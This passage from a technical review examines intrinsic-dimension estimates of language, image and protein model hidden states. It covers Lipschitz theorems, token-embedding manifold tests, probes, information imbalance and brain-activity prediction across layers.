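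4. The estimates nevertheless rise from layer to layer.
5. The estimates therefore do not track the true ID, and their error is not even constant enough to allow comparisons between layers.

### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer show that the MLE converges to the pointwise dimension, the small-radius limit that defines the true ID. This requires the number of points n to go to infinity and the number of neighbours k to grow more slowly, so that k/n goes to zero. TwoNN also converges to the pointwise dimension. Both derivations assume the points come from a continuous density on a manifold.

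A map f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that, for all x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

Tripling every coordinate is Lipschitz with L = 3. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, has L = 1, so it never moves two points farther apart. Matrix multiplication, softmax, normalisation and the addition of a layer's output to the residual stream are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of Lipschitz maps. Standard attention is an exception because no single L works for inputs of every size, but Schulte and Rügamer explain in an appendix that an L exists for any bounded set of inputs. This restriction matters little in practice. The five models that Cheng and colleagues studied normalise hidden states before attention, which keeps its inputs within a bounded region.

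Mixture-of-experts models are another exception, since a tiny change in a hidden state can send a token to different experts. The conclusion should still hold for them, because the routing divides the space into a finite number of regions and the map is Lipschitz within each. The map can move the pieces of a set apart, but it cannot raise the dimension of any piece.

The proof of step 3 is short. Let μ be the input cloud and ν the output cloud, and let y = f(x). Every input point within a distance ρ of x ends up within Lρ of y, so the larger ball contains at least as large a share of its cloud:

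ν(B(y, Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ))

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(Lρ), which is negative when ρ is small, reverses the inequality:

log ν(B(y, Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L)

As ρ shrinks, log ρ goes to minus infinity while log L stays fixed, so log L becomes negligible. The left side becomes the pointwise dimension of the output, and the right side becomes that of the input.

The proof concerns one point at a time, so the result also covers data on several separate manifolds. Mixing several kinds of images cannot explain the rising estimates either, because they still rose when Schulte and Rügamer estimated the ID of each photograph category separately in ResNet-34, an image network.

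If the theorem holds, some earlier findings of rising dimension cannot be literally true of the pointwise dimension. For example, *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ReLU increased the dimension of its inputs by an average factor of 1.16.

However, the theorem does not rule out the later fall. Estimates in an image network could be wrong about the rise but right about the fall, so Schulte and Rügamer's proof does not fully support their conclusion that the curves are "not at all indicative" of the true ID.

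### For text, the true dimension is zero

Schulte and Rügamer prove a more drastic result for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens, which is a finite number. Even the set of texts of all lengths is countable, meaning that its members can be listed one by one. Each text produces one hidden state at a given layer and position, so the possible hidden states are countable too.

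A countable cloud of hidden states has a pointwise dimension of zero. If a hidden state occurs with probability c > 0, every ball around it contains at least a share c of the cloud, no matter how small the radius r is. As r shrinks, log c stays fixed while log r goes to minus infinity, so their ratio goes to zero. This holds at every layer, even if the layers are not Lipschitz.

In this strict sense, every positive ID estimate for text is too high, whether the profile is rising or falling. The advice to read an estimate of 20 as "at least 20" must therefore refer to some other definition of dimension.

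The zero result also conflicts with the first step of the argument. The proof that the estimators converge to the pointwise dimension assumes a continuous density, which a countable set of texts does not have. The estimators would not converge to zero, because if a researcher kept sampling 20-token texts, the points would eventually repeat, many nearest-neighbour distances would be zero, and TwoNN would be undefined.

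Digital images are also finite in number, since each pixel takes one of a limited set of values. Schulte and Rügamer do not apply the zero result to images because they regard an image's limited precision as a technical approximation to continuous light, whereas there is no smooth path from one word to another. But a researcher could make a similar approximation for text by treating the hidden states as samples from a continuous space. This would ignore only gaps far smaller than the distances between the sampled points.

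### Whether token embeddings form a manifold

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether a model's token embeddings look like samples from a smooth space. For each token, they counted how many other tokens lie within a radius r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. The slope estimates the dimension near that token. On a manifold that does not bend too sharply, the slope should stay the same over the range of radii tested.

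They also tested the looser hypothesis that the embeddings form a fibre bundle, a lower-dimensional space with extra directions attached to every point. For example, a long solid tube is three-dimensional up close but looks like a line from afar. In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
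|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

All models except Pythia also had tokens that failed the fibre-bundle test, though far fewer of them. Some of these tokens, such as "affect" and "monitor", have several meanings or grammatical roles. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the embeddings do not form a manifold in any of the four models.

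The counts alone are limited evidence. They amount to about 0.1% of each vocabulary, and a test at the 0.001 level used here would reject that share by chance without a correction for the number of tokens tested. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, so the result depends on that correction. They also acknowledge that a failed test can mean the space is a manifold with very sharp bends.

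The local dimensions vary widely between tokens, which is another reason to doubt that one number describes the embeddings. At the smaller radii, the middle half of GPT-2's tokens had estimates between 20 and 531. The estimates also depend on the radius, with Mistral's median falling from 48 at smaller radii to 6 at larger ones.

The Lipschitz theorem still holds, because it does not require the cloud to be a manifold. But irregularities in the cloud are a problem for the estimators, which combine all the neighbourhoods into one number. Robinson and colleagues tested the embeddings before the first layer, not the hidden states in later layers, but they prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embeddings generally persist into a model's output.

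### A strip that becomes a square

The pointwise dimension is defined in the limit as distances shrink to zero, but a researcher may want to know how many directions matter at the distances between the sampled texts. No theorem rules out a rise in that number across layers.

Suppose 1,000 points are placed at random on a flat strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. A point's nearest neighbour is about 0.0005 away on average, which is five times the width of the strip. The distances between neighbours therefore depend almost entirely on their positions along the strip, and TwoNN should estimate a dimension of about 1.1. If a layer stretches the width 10,000-fold, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2, even though the true ID is 2 before and after the stretch.

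The theorem holds in this example, with L = 10,000, but it does not limit the estimate. At a distance of ρ = 0.0005, log ρ is −7.6 and log L is 9.2, so log L is far from negligible. The larger ball in the proof has a radius of Lρ = 5 and contains the entire square, so the inequality means only that the square contains at least as many points as a small piece of the strip.

A single layer is unlikely to stretch one direction 10,000 times more than another, but a much smaller difference is enough. If the strip becomes 250 times wider, its width is ten times the average distance to the nearest neighbour. Seven layers could do this if each widened the strip by a factor of 2.2. Shrinking the length instead would have the same effect, because the estimators use only ratios of distances.

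An appendix to *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the same explanation for rising estimates. If one coordinate of a manifold is far larger than the others, the manifold looks one-dimensional. A network that shrinks this coordinate raises the measured dimension without changing the true one. The networks in that study processed artificial data without a dominant coordinate, and the measured dimension of their representations fell steadily with depth.

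Real images have dominant directions, such as brightness, and Ansuini and colleagues produced a hump in a small network by adding random brightness to its inputs. *Prune and distill* (2022) reports a similar curve in the visual cortex of rats, where the TwoNN estimate for neurons' responses to objects rose over the first areas of the visual pathway and then fell. Earlier work had shown that this pathway removes information about brightness and contrast. It is less clear which directions shrink or grow in language models.

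Facco and colleagues, who invented TwoNN, did not want the infinitesimal limit. They give the example of a simulated molecule with N atoms, whose possible positions have 3N dimensions if the chemical bonds can stretch. An estimator with unlimited data should return 3N, which they call "clearly irrelevant for practical purposes", because the molecule can move appreciably in far fewer directions. Di Noia and colleagues make the same point with a slightly noisy sine curve, for which TwoNN gives about 2. Their method selects larger neighbourhoods and recovers the curve's single dimension.

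Measuring dimension at a finite scale requires choosing a scale, and the data may not single one out. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates* (2026) tests a five-dimensional cube with slight noise in 100 coordinates. With 100,000 points, the TwoNN estimate reached 9.5 and was still rising. Correcting for the noise recovered the five dimensions to within a few percent, but only if the samples covered some range of distances larger than the noise and smaller than the cube. With twice the noise, no such range existed. A layer's ID estimate is therefore incomplete without the number of points and the neighbourhood scale.

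Schulte and Rügamer's theorem shows that a rising profile is not a rise in pointwise dimension. It does not settle whether the representations vary appreciably in more directions at the distances between neighbouring texts. Neither the paper nor its appendices address this finite-scale dimension.

### Attention brings in dimensions from other tokens

The theorem also assumes that each cloud is a function of the cloud one layer earlier. This is true when a cloud contains a layer's entire output, as in the image networks that Ansuini and colleagues studied. A last-token cloud violates the assumption because attention adds information from earlier tokens to the final token's hidden state.

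The true dimension of the last-token vectors can rise even when every operation in a layer is Lipschitz. For example, in a set of two-token texts, the first token's vector could depend on a number t between 0 and 1 while the last token is always the same. Before the first layer, all the last-token vectors coincide, so their cloud has dimension 0. If attention copies t into the last token's vector, the cloud becomes a line segment, which has dimension 1.

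The theorem applies to all the tokens together. In a model with 4,096 coordinates per hidden state, a text of 20 tokens has 81,920 coordinates at each layer. Each layer computes the next set from those numbers alone, so the dimension of the cloud formed by all the tokens cannot rise. The last-token cloud uses only 4,096 of those coordinates, so its dimension can never exceed that of the full cloud, but it can rise within that limit as attention collects information from the other tokens.

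The same objection applies to the vision transformers that Schulte and Rügamer tested. They used the hidden state of a special token that summarises the image. This token starts from the same learned vector for every image, so its cloud begins as a single point and has to spread out.

Schulte and Rügamer mention that a hidden state depends on earlier tokens, but they do not discuss how this affects the layer-by-layer theorem. Their zero-dimension proof avoids the problem because it treats each hidden state as a function of the whole prompt. Strictly, therefore, the last-token cloud of a language model has dimension zero at every layer, with or without attention. But the estimators require treating text as approximately continuous, and under that assumption the layer-by-layer theorem cannot rule out a real rise in the dimension of last-token clouds.

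### What the rising estimates reflect

Schulte and Rügamer also looked for the cause of the curves in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They found that the distances between neighbouring last-token states grow from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to the first and 64th neighbours grow by about the same amount, so the ratios shrink towards one and the estimates rise. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grow slightly faster, and the estimates fall.

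Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.10, and a layer adds a new component to each hidden state, at right angles to the existing ones. If the new components are all at distance 1 from one another, each squared distance grows by 1. The two distances become 1.41 and 1.49, and their ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05. If these are the median ratios across all points, the TwoNN estimate rises from about 7 to 14.

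Such an addition requires many directions. In D dimensions, at most D + 1 points can be equally far from one another, so exactly equal distances among 10,000 texts would require 9,999 dimensions. Roughly equal distances require fewer, but still many. Ratios that shrink this way are a sign that the texts now differ in more directions.

The hidden states also get longer across the layers, in a pattern very similar to that of the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer think this growth very likely drives the distances, and therefore the estimates. But growth alone cannot raise an estimate, because doubling every hidden state doubles every distance and leaves the ratios between distances unchanged. In the convolutional image networks they tested, the hidden states tend to get shorter with depth, but the estimates still rise and fall.

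They rule out two other explanations. One is the ambient dimension, which is 4,096 at every layer of these language models. The other is the average cosine similarity between hidden states, which measures how closely the states point in the same direction. This similarity stays near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia, except in the last layer.

The evidence against cosine similarity is weaker. 10,000 texts form about 50 million pairs, and only a tiny share of them are near neighbours, so the average cosine similarity could stay constant while the angles between neighbours change. If all hidden states in a layer have the same length, the ratios can change only if these angles do.

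Schulte and Rügamer found that matrix entropy matches the ID estimates most closely, following them in the three language models, four convolutional networks and three vision transformers. They suggest that changes in how variance is spread over linear directions may drive the ID profile.

An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues shows that the spread of variance cannot be the whole explanation. They used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the last hidden layer of an image network and got about 18. They then generated a Gaussian cloud with the same variances and correlations, and therefore the same matrix entropy, apart from sampling error. The estimate for this cloud was about 100 times higher, and it kept growing with the number of points. Neighbour distances also depend on how a cloud of points curves, which matrix entropy does not capture.

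### Three meanings of "artifact"

Calling the ID profile an artifact can mean that the estimator alone produces it, that the sample of texts produces it, or that it is a real property mislabeled as intrinsic dimension. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

The estimator alone probably does not cause the hump. The same method gave a nearly flat curve for an image network with random weights, and it gave low estimates at every layer when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the text. Linear measures, which do not use neighbour distances, also rise and fall in last-token clouds. The estimator does affect the height of the curve, because its error depends on the shape of the cloud.

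The sample has a larger effect. Osman and colleagues showed that the mix of final words can reverse a comparison between word classes and create a late peak, but that it does not explain the central peak.

The evidence best supports the view that the profile reflects a real property of the hidden states, but that "intrinsic dimension" is the wrong name for it. Schulte and Rügamer themselves think that such consistent curves in independently trained networks must reflect something important about their geometry, which they would describe as the spread of variance over linear directions. Another description, which also fits the Gaussian experiment, is the number of directions in which neighbouring texts differ appreciably at a stated scale.

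The choice of name affects how researchers should judge new estimators. Schulte and Rügamer propose a minimum requirement: estimates should never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. An estimator that reported that the strip had become a square would fail this requirement, while one that always returned zero would pass. Their theorem does not imply the requirement for last-token clouds unless one accepts that the true dimension of all text is zero.

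## Which layers carry abstraction and transfer

Even if the ID profile measures something other than dimension, its peak might still mark the layers where a model forms an abstract representation of a text's meaning. Researchers usually call hidden states more abstract when surface details, such as sentence length or exact wording, become harder to recover from them, while grammar and meaning become easier to recover. They mainly test this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the hidden states of one layer. Transfer is a more practical test, which measures how well the hidden states serve a task the model was not trained on.

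The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that every layer preserves every surface detail in principle, even when the detail is harder to recover. A probe can fail because extracting the detail takes a larger classifier or more training examples, so which layers seem to carry abstract content depends partly on the probe.

### After the peak in protein and image models

Valeriani and colleagues studied three protein models from the ESM-2 family and three iGPT models, which generate images pixel by pixel. They counted how many of each point's nearest neighbours in a layer had the same label as the point, rather than training probes.

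For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group of proteins that share an ancestor although their sequences may look very different. The test excluded close relatives, so it measured only distant kinship. In the first third of the layers, the ID estimates rose to a peak of between 20 and 32, depending on the model. They then dropped to a plateau of between 5 and 7 that lasted for more than half of the network. The share of neighbours from the same superfamily grew throughout the peak, reached about 0.8 on the plateau, and fell to 0.4 by the last hidden layer.

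For images, the label was one of 300 classes of photograph. The share of neighbours with the right label was highest about 40% of the way through the network, at 0.15 in the small model, 0.27 in the medium one and 0.35 in the large one. Chance would give about 0.003. In the medium and large models, the ID estimate has a local minimum at this depth, between two peaks. The minimum is about 22 and the peaks are 28 and 32, so these layers are low-dimensional only relative to the peaks. The small model has no second peak, so it has no such minimum, but its share of neighbours with the right label is still highest at the same depth.

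Valeriani and colleagues interpret the curves as three stages, in which the model expands the data into many dimensions, compresses them into a few meaningful ones, and then decodes them to reconstruct the input. The stages also appeared in this order during the training of a protein model with 650 million weights, where the peak formed first and the plateau sank later. The researchers propose using the minimum of the curve to choose the best layer when there are no labels. In a different protein model, using a plateau layer instead of the last layer to search for related proteins improved accuracy by about 6%.

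### At the peak in language models

Cheng and colleagues trained five kinds of probe on the last-token hidden states of their five language models:

| Probe | Question | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | Which of five ranges does the length fall in? | surface |
| Word Content | Which of 1,000 given words does the sentence contain? | surface |
| Bigram Shift | Are two neighbouring words in the wrong order? | grammar |
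| Coordination Inversion | Are two joined clauses in the wrong order? | meaning |
| Odd Man Out | Is one noun or verb a random substitute? | meaning |

Each probe was a network with one hidden layer of 200 units. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer, so the probes were not succeeding by memorising arbitrary answers.

The two surface probes got worse as the ID estimate rose. Accuracy on sentence length began to drop sharply at or shortly before the start of the peak. Accuracy on word content fell after the first few layers and tended to recover after the peak, perhaps because particular words matter again for predicting the next one. The other three probes reached their best accuracy, or close to it, within the peak. Their accuracy then mostly stayed level, although in OLMo it sometimes rose again near the second peak. The pattern for grammar and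 meaning was the same in smaller and larger Pythia models.

OPT is the most informative case because its peak comes so late. Its probes for grammar and meaning reached their best accuracy later than the other models' did, and its accuracy on sentence length stayed fairly stable until the peak began. These results suggest that the change in content is tied to the peak rather than to a fixed depth. But the sentence-length result may have another explanation. Only OPT adds position vectors to its embeddings, and the last token's position gives the length of the sentence, so OPT's hidden states contain information about sentence length from the start.

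The five probes come from a standard set of ten. Cheng and colleagues dropped two probes of sentence structure because the results were hard to interpret, and three of tense and grammatical number because accuracy was near its ceiling across the layers. They suspected that accidental regularities in the data explained this high accuracy. If they were wrong, some grammatical information is easy to recover long before the peak.

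The transfer tests used 25,000 film reviews and about 30,600 online comments, half of them toxic. Cheng and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer and left the language model unchanged. In all five models, accuracy on both tasks levelled off within the intrinsic-dimension peak and stayed high through the last layer.

### Information imbalance

Probes test only the properties that a researcher has thought of. Cheng and colleagues therefore also compared layers by their neighbours, using a measure called information imbalance. Take N texts and two sets of hidden states for them, A and B, which can come from two layers or two models. For each text i, find its nearest neighbour j in A. Then rank all the other texts by their distance from i in B, and let r_ij^B be the rank of j. The information imbalance is

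Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) Σ r_ij^B, summing over each text i and its nearest neighbour j in A

If neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, the ranks are small and Δ is close to 0. If neighbours in A are unrelated to neighbours in B, the average rank is N/2 and Δ is 1. With 10,000 texts, a Δ of 0.1 corresponds to an average rank of 500.

The measure has a direction, unlike most similarity measures. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, illustrate this with the parabola y = x², where y can be calculated from x but the sign of x can't be recovered from y. Suppose many values of x are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Points that are close in x are also close in y, so Δ(x → y) is almost 0. But a point's nearest neighbour in y has the opposite sign of x half the time, so Δ(y → x) is 2/3.

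In most of the models, the imbalance from a layer to the first layer was high around the ID peak, so texts that were neighbours at the peak were often not neighbours at the first layer. Near the input, a last-token hidden state depends mostly on the final token, so this result mainly reflects the final token having less influence on which texts are close. Osman and colleagues found that texts ending in the same noun remain close together in the middle layers, so the final token still matters there. For each layer, Cheng and colleagues also counted how many of the following layers it predicts with an imbalance of at most 0.1. The count dipped at the peak, which suggests that the content changes again afterwards.

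When different models were compared, imbalances below 0.1 were concentrated where both models were at their peaks, even when one of them was OPT, whose peak is at a different depth. Separately trained models thus arrange texts in similar ways at the peak. Representations from OPT and Pythia, which had the highest ID estimates, predicted neighbours in the other models better than the other models' representations predicted theirs. Low imbalances also occurred outside the peaks, so two models can have similar representations without a high ID estimate. Cheng and colleagues tried three other similarity measures, but only one gave interpretable results, which were broadly similar to those from imbalance.

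### Peak height, peak onset and surprisal

If the peak is where a model analyses its input, better models might have higher or earlier peaks. Cheng and colleagues tested this by comparing the peak with the model's average surprisal, which is lower when the model predicts better. Peak height had the non-significant correlation of −0.46 with surprisal mentioned earlier. Later peaks were associated with higher surprisal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01). Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model that finishes its analysis early has more layers left to refine its prediction.

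Both correlations use 15 points, one for each combination of five models and three text collections. The points are not independent, since each model contributes three. This is a serious problem for peak onset, which hardly varies between collections and so has only about five distinct values, four of them close together. With five independent points, even a rank correlation of 0.9 would have a p-value of 0.08.

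Peak height varies more between collections, which makes its correlation with prediction quality harder to interpret. BookCorpus had the lowest peaks, and if the models also predict it less well than the other collections, part of the correlation comes from differences between texts, not between models. A convincing test would need many more models, preferably ones that differ mainly in prediction quality.

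### How far the two findings conflict

The studies by Valeriani and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues differ in nearly every choice that could affect the answer:

| | Valeriani and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | mainly proteins and images | text |
| One point per sequence | average of all tokens | last token |
| Test of content | labels of nearest neighbours | trained classifiers |
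| Best layers | after the first peak | from the peak onwards |

The difference in the last row resolves much of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues located the layers where good performance begins, while Valeriani and colleagues located the layers where it is best. In the language models, accuracy stays high after the ID peak, so the layers with lower ID estimates transfer well too. Useful content therefore first appears at high dimension and is still available at low dimension. Whether the fall in dimension improves anything remains in dispute. It seemed to for proteins, but for text the trained classifiers gained little.

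The choice of test could explain this difference. Suppose 10,000 texts belong to two equally common classes, and one coordinate of the hidden state is 0 for one class and 1 for the other. The texts also vary in 20 directions unrelated to the class, each with a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier can learn to use only the class coordinate and make no errors. But about 30% of the texts have a nearest neighbour in the wrong class, because the distances depend mostly on the unrelated directions. If a later layer removes 18 of those 20 directions, almost every nearest neighbour is in the right class, while the classifier still makes no errors. Falling dimension would then improve the nearest-neighbour score used by Valeriani and colleagues without changing the linear-classifier score used by Cheng and colleagues.

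A preliminary experiment by Valeriani and colleagues fits this explanation. They found three peaks in the ID profile of Llama-2-70B on sentences from film reviews. Neighbouring sentences were most likely to express the same sentiment at the first minimum, 30% of the way through the network. Sentiment was also one of the tasks on which Cheng and colleagues' classifiers stopped improving within the peak. The kind of data therefore can't be the only reason for the conflict, although the experiment covered only one model and one dataset.

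Averaging the tokens probably matters less. Acevedo and colleagues compared ways of representing a sentence in DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights. They took English sentences from novels and their Italian translations, and measured the information imbalance between their representations, which is low when a sentence's neighbours in one language predict its neighbours in the other well. The two versions share a meaning but few words, so a low imbalance suggests that a layer represents meaning.

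The central layers had the lowest imbalance whether Acevedo and colleagues used a single token, concatenated the vectors of several tokens, or averaged them. Averaging gave the lowest values, perhaps because it removes information about word positions, which differ between a sentence and its translation. The experiment can't show whether the best layers are at an ID peak or just after one, because the researchers located them by depth and did not estimate ID.

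They also compared pairs of photographs from the same class. In the largest iGPT model, one photograph's neighbours best predicted the other's about 42% of the way through the layers, close to the depth that Valeriani and colleagues had found with labels. In DINOv2, another image model, the last layer was best. The training task evidently affects where meaning is easiest to find. Returning to surface details in the final layers would help a model reconstruct pixels or words, which DINOv2 is not trained to do.

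Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, complicate both findings. They ran about 9,200 multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects through Llama and Mistral models and looked for clusters among the last-token hidden states. In Llama-3-8B, the ID estimate peaked at about layer 16 of 32. When each question followed five solved examples, the clusters matched the subjects best much earlier, at layer 3 or 4. Clusters that matched the answer letter formed after the ID peak, most clearly in models fine-tuned on such questions.

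The groupings' agreement with subjects reached 0.82 in the five-example condition, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But the examples came from a pool of only five per subject, so all the questions in a subject shared the same example text, and a model could group them by wording without recognising the subject. Without examples, the agreement was below 0.27 and stayed near its highest level until about layer 13, still before the peak.

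This makes it too simple to say that abstract content appears at the peak. A text's topic is part of its meaning, but a model can identify it early because individual words reveal a lot about it. Detecting two swapped clauses requires information about how the words combine. Doimo and colleagues also found that the clusters in Llama-2-7B went through the same two phases without a clear ID peak.

### Predicting brain activity

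Brain recordings offer a different test of transfer, because researchers don't have to decide in advance which linguistic properties matter. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. fMRI tracks activity in small cubes of the brain called voxels. The researchers ran the same stories through three sizes of OPT and through Pythia-6.9B, then trained a linear model to predict each voxel's activity from each layer's hidden states.

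Middle layers gave the best predictions. Across the layers of the three OPT models, prediction accuracy correlated with the ID estimate at 0.85, after adjustment for model width. Cheng and Antonello estimated ID from 20-word texts unrelated to the podcasts, so the estimate describes a layer's general behaviour rather than its response to these stories.

They also tried two linear measures, the number of principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance and the participation ratio. The correlations with prediction accuracy within each model, averaged over voxels, were:

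| Measure | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIDE | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

In OPT, the linear measures do about as well as GRIDE, so the result does not depend on using a nonlinear measure of dimension. Pythia's training history is somewhat better evidence than these correlations, since any two curves that rise and fall with depth can be correlated. The layer with the highest ID estimate changed during training, and in the finished model it was layer 13, which also best predicted brain activity.

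Cheng and Antonello conclude that a model first builds up a rich description of the text and then turns it into a prediction of the next word, and that brain activity resembles the first phase. In OPT-1.3B, layer 17 predicted brain activity best. From that layer on, the hidden states rapidly became better at predicting the next word and worse at predicting brain activity.

The follow-up, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, added more models and recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. When a statistical model included both the ID estimate and surprisal at each layer, surprisal did not help predict fMRI accuracy. For the electrodes, both helped predict accuracy, but the effect of the ID estimate was about four times as large.

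The follow-up also tested the direction of cause. Training one layer of a speech model to better predict fMRI responses raised its ID estimate and made meaning easier to recover from it. The researchers then built random features of the words with ID estimates above 150, but the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity levelled off at about 0.04. The best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 with far lower estimates. High dimension is therefore not enough to make hidden states useful. The paper also calls it necessary, but the random features can't show that.

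A third study found the best layers just after the peak. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, fed captions of photographs to language models and used the models' representations to predict brain activity recorded from eight people as they looked at the photographs. They focused on visual areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. In the two best models, predictions were most accurate in the layers immediately after the last stretch of high ID estimates. The same layers best matched the participants' judgements of which photographs were similar.

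Bavaresco and colleagues take this result as support for the view that abstract content emerges at the peak. The result fits the compression account of Valeriani and colleagues at least as well, since the best layers come after the estimated dimension has fallen. The choice of models may also matter, because both had received extra training on tasks such as finding texts with similar meanings, which the models in the podcast studies had not.

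### Why high or low dimension might help

*High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) compared 568 layers from image networks. Layers with a higher linear dimension better predicted activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and humans, and they also made it easier to learn new categories of images. The theoretical explanation is that a linear classifier can only use directions in which the hidden states vary, so a layer with more dimensions is more likely to include the ones a new task needs.

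Sorscher and colleagues developed a more exact theory for learning a category from a few examples. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, explain and test it. The classifier averages m examples of each category and assigns a new item to the nearer average. In the simplest case, the two categories have the same spread and their main directions of variation do not line up with each other or with the line between their centres. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

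SNR = ½ S √(mD)

where S is the squared distance between the centres relative to the squared spread of a category, and D is the participation ratio within a category. The error rate is the share of a bell curve that lies more than SNR standard deviations above its mean. With one example of each category, S = 0.5 and D = 16, the SNR is 1 and the error rate is 16%. If D rises to 64, the SNR doubles and the error rate falls to 2.3%.

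High dimension helps when a category's average comes from only a few examples and is therefore inaccurate. The error in the average points in a random direction, and so does the new item's deviation from its category's centre. In many dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so the error and the deviation seldom add up to a wrong answer.

The argument for low dimension is that it removes irrelevant variation. If a network removes differences in brightness, for example, a change in lighting can no longer push an image into the wrong category. Elmoznino and Bonner list robustness to noise and better separation of categories among the benefits other researchers have claimed for low dimension. Methods based on neighbours benefit most because they can't learn to ignore an irrelevant direction, as the example with 20 such directions shows.

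These arguments are compatible because an ID estimate counts both useful and irrelevant variation. Random features have many directions that serve no task. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* likewise reports that a method for learning new objects from a few examples is very accurate with a trained image network but works poorly with a randomly initialised one.

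St-Yves and colleagues also found that the two routes to accuracy trade off. In both image networks and the human visual cortex, S tended to fall when D rose, and to rise when D fell. Accuracy improved in the early and middle layers of the networks because D increased, and across the areas of the visual cortex because category centres moved apart.

A similar trade-off could explain why probe accuracy in language models stays level after the ID peak. According to the formula, the error rate stays the same if D falls to a quarter of its value and S doubles. This is only a conjecture for text, because St-Yves and colleagues studied images, and D measures the linear dimension within one category, not the intrinsic dimension of a whole point cloud. Researchers could test it by measuring S and D for categories such as favourable and unfavourable reviews at every layer of a language model.

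## Whether the dimension follows difficulty, truth and decisions

Difficult or confusing text might make a model's hidden states vary in more ways, which would raise the intrinsic dimension (ID) estimate. Researchers have looked for these effects by comparing ID across kinds of sentences, kinds of writing, and right and wrong answers. In nearly all of these comparisons, the texts also differ in length, vocabulary or surprisal.

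### Surprisal across text collections

Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, ran more than two dozen text collections through three OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights. For each collection, they estimated the dimension of the last-token cloud at every layer and kept the highest estimate. This maximum rose with perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal. The rank correlation was 0.51 for the largest model and 0.66 for the smallest.

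Collections with low estimated dimension were also easier to fine-tune on. But the researchers measured ease by the model's perplexity during and after fine-tuning, so a collection that the model predicted badly before fine-tuning could score badly whatever its dimension.

The number of distinct tokens in a collection correlated with the ID estimate at 0.50, about as strongly as perplexity did. Average text length did not predict the estimate. Collections with larger vocabularies did not have higher perplexity, so vocabulary cannot explain why ID and perplexity rise together.

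In 2023, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni interpreted a low intrinsic dimension (ID) as a sign of success, because a model that has learned a kind of text can compress it. Consistent with this view, permuting the tokens within each WikiText sequence raised both the perplexity and the ID estimate. A year later, the same three researchers and four others found that shuffling lowers the estimate. The final tokens may explain the conflict. If most of the 2023 sequences ended in a full stop, permuting them replaced that full stop with thousands of different words across the sequences. The later sequences ended at arbitrary words both before and after shuffling.

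### Easier and harder sentences

*Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression* compared whole collections, which differ in many ways at once. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* instead used pairs of English sentences built to differ in one structural feature. It ran the pairs through six models and compared the TwoNN estimates with each model's generic peak, which is its ID peak on ordinary WikiText passages.

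| Contrast | Simpler sentence | More complex sentence | Where the complex sentences have higher estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination and subordination | The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting … | The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting … | from around the generic peak onwards |
| Right-branching and centre-embedding | The politicians advised the potters that were waiting | The potters that the politicians advised were waiting | mostly before the generic peak |
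| Unambiguous and ambiguous attachment | The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold | The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold | slightly, in most layers |

The sentences for the first contrast had four clauses, and in the subordinated version each clause sat inside the one before it. The estimates for the two versions were almost the same in the early layers and separated at or just before the generic peak, except in Qwen, where they separated much earlier. The gap was smaller with three clauses and slight or absent with two. Joining the clauses with "or" gave lower estimates than joining them with "that" but, in five of the six models, higher estimates than joining them with "and". The researchers conjecture that "or" adds complexity because it introduces alternatives.

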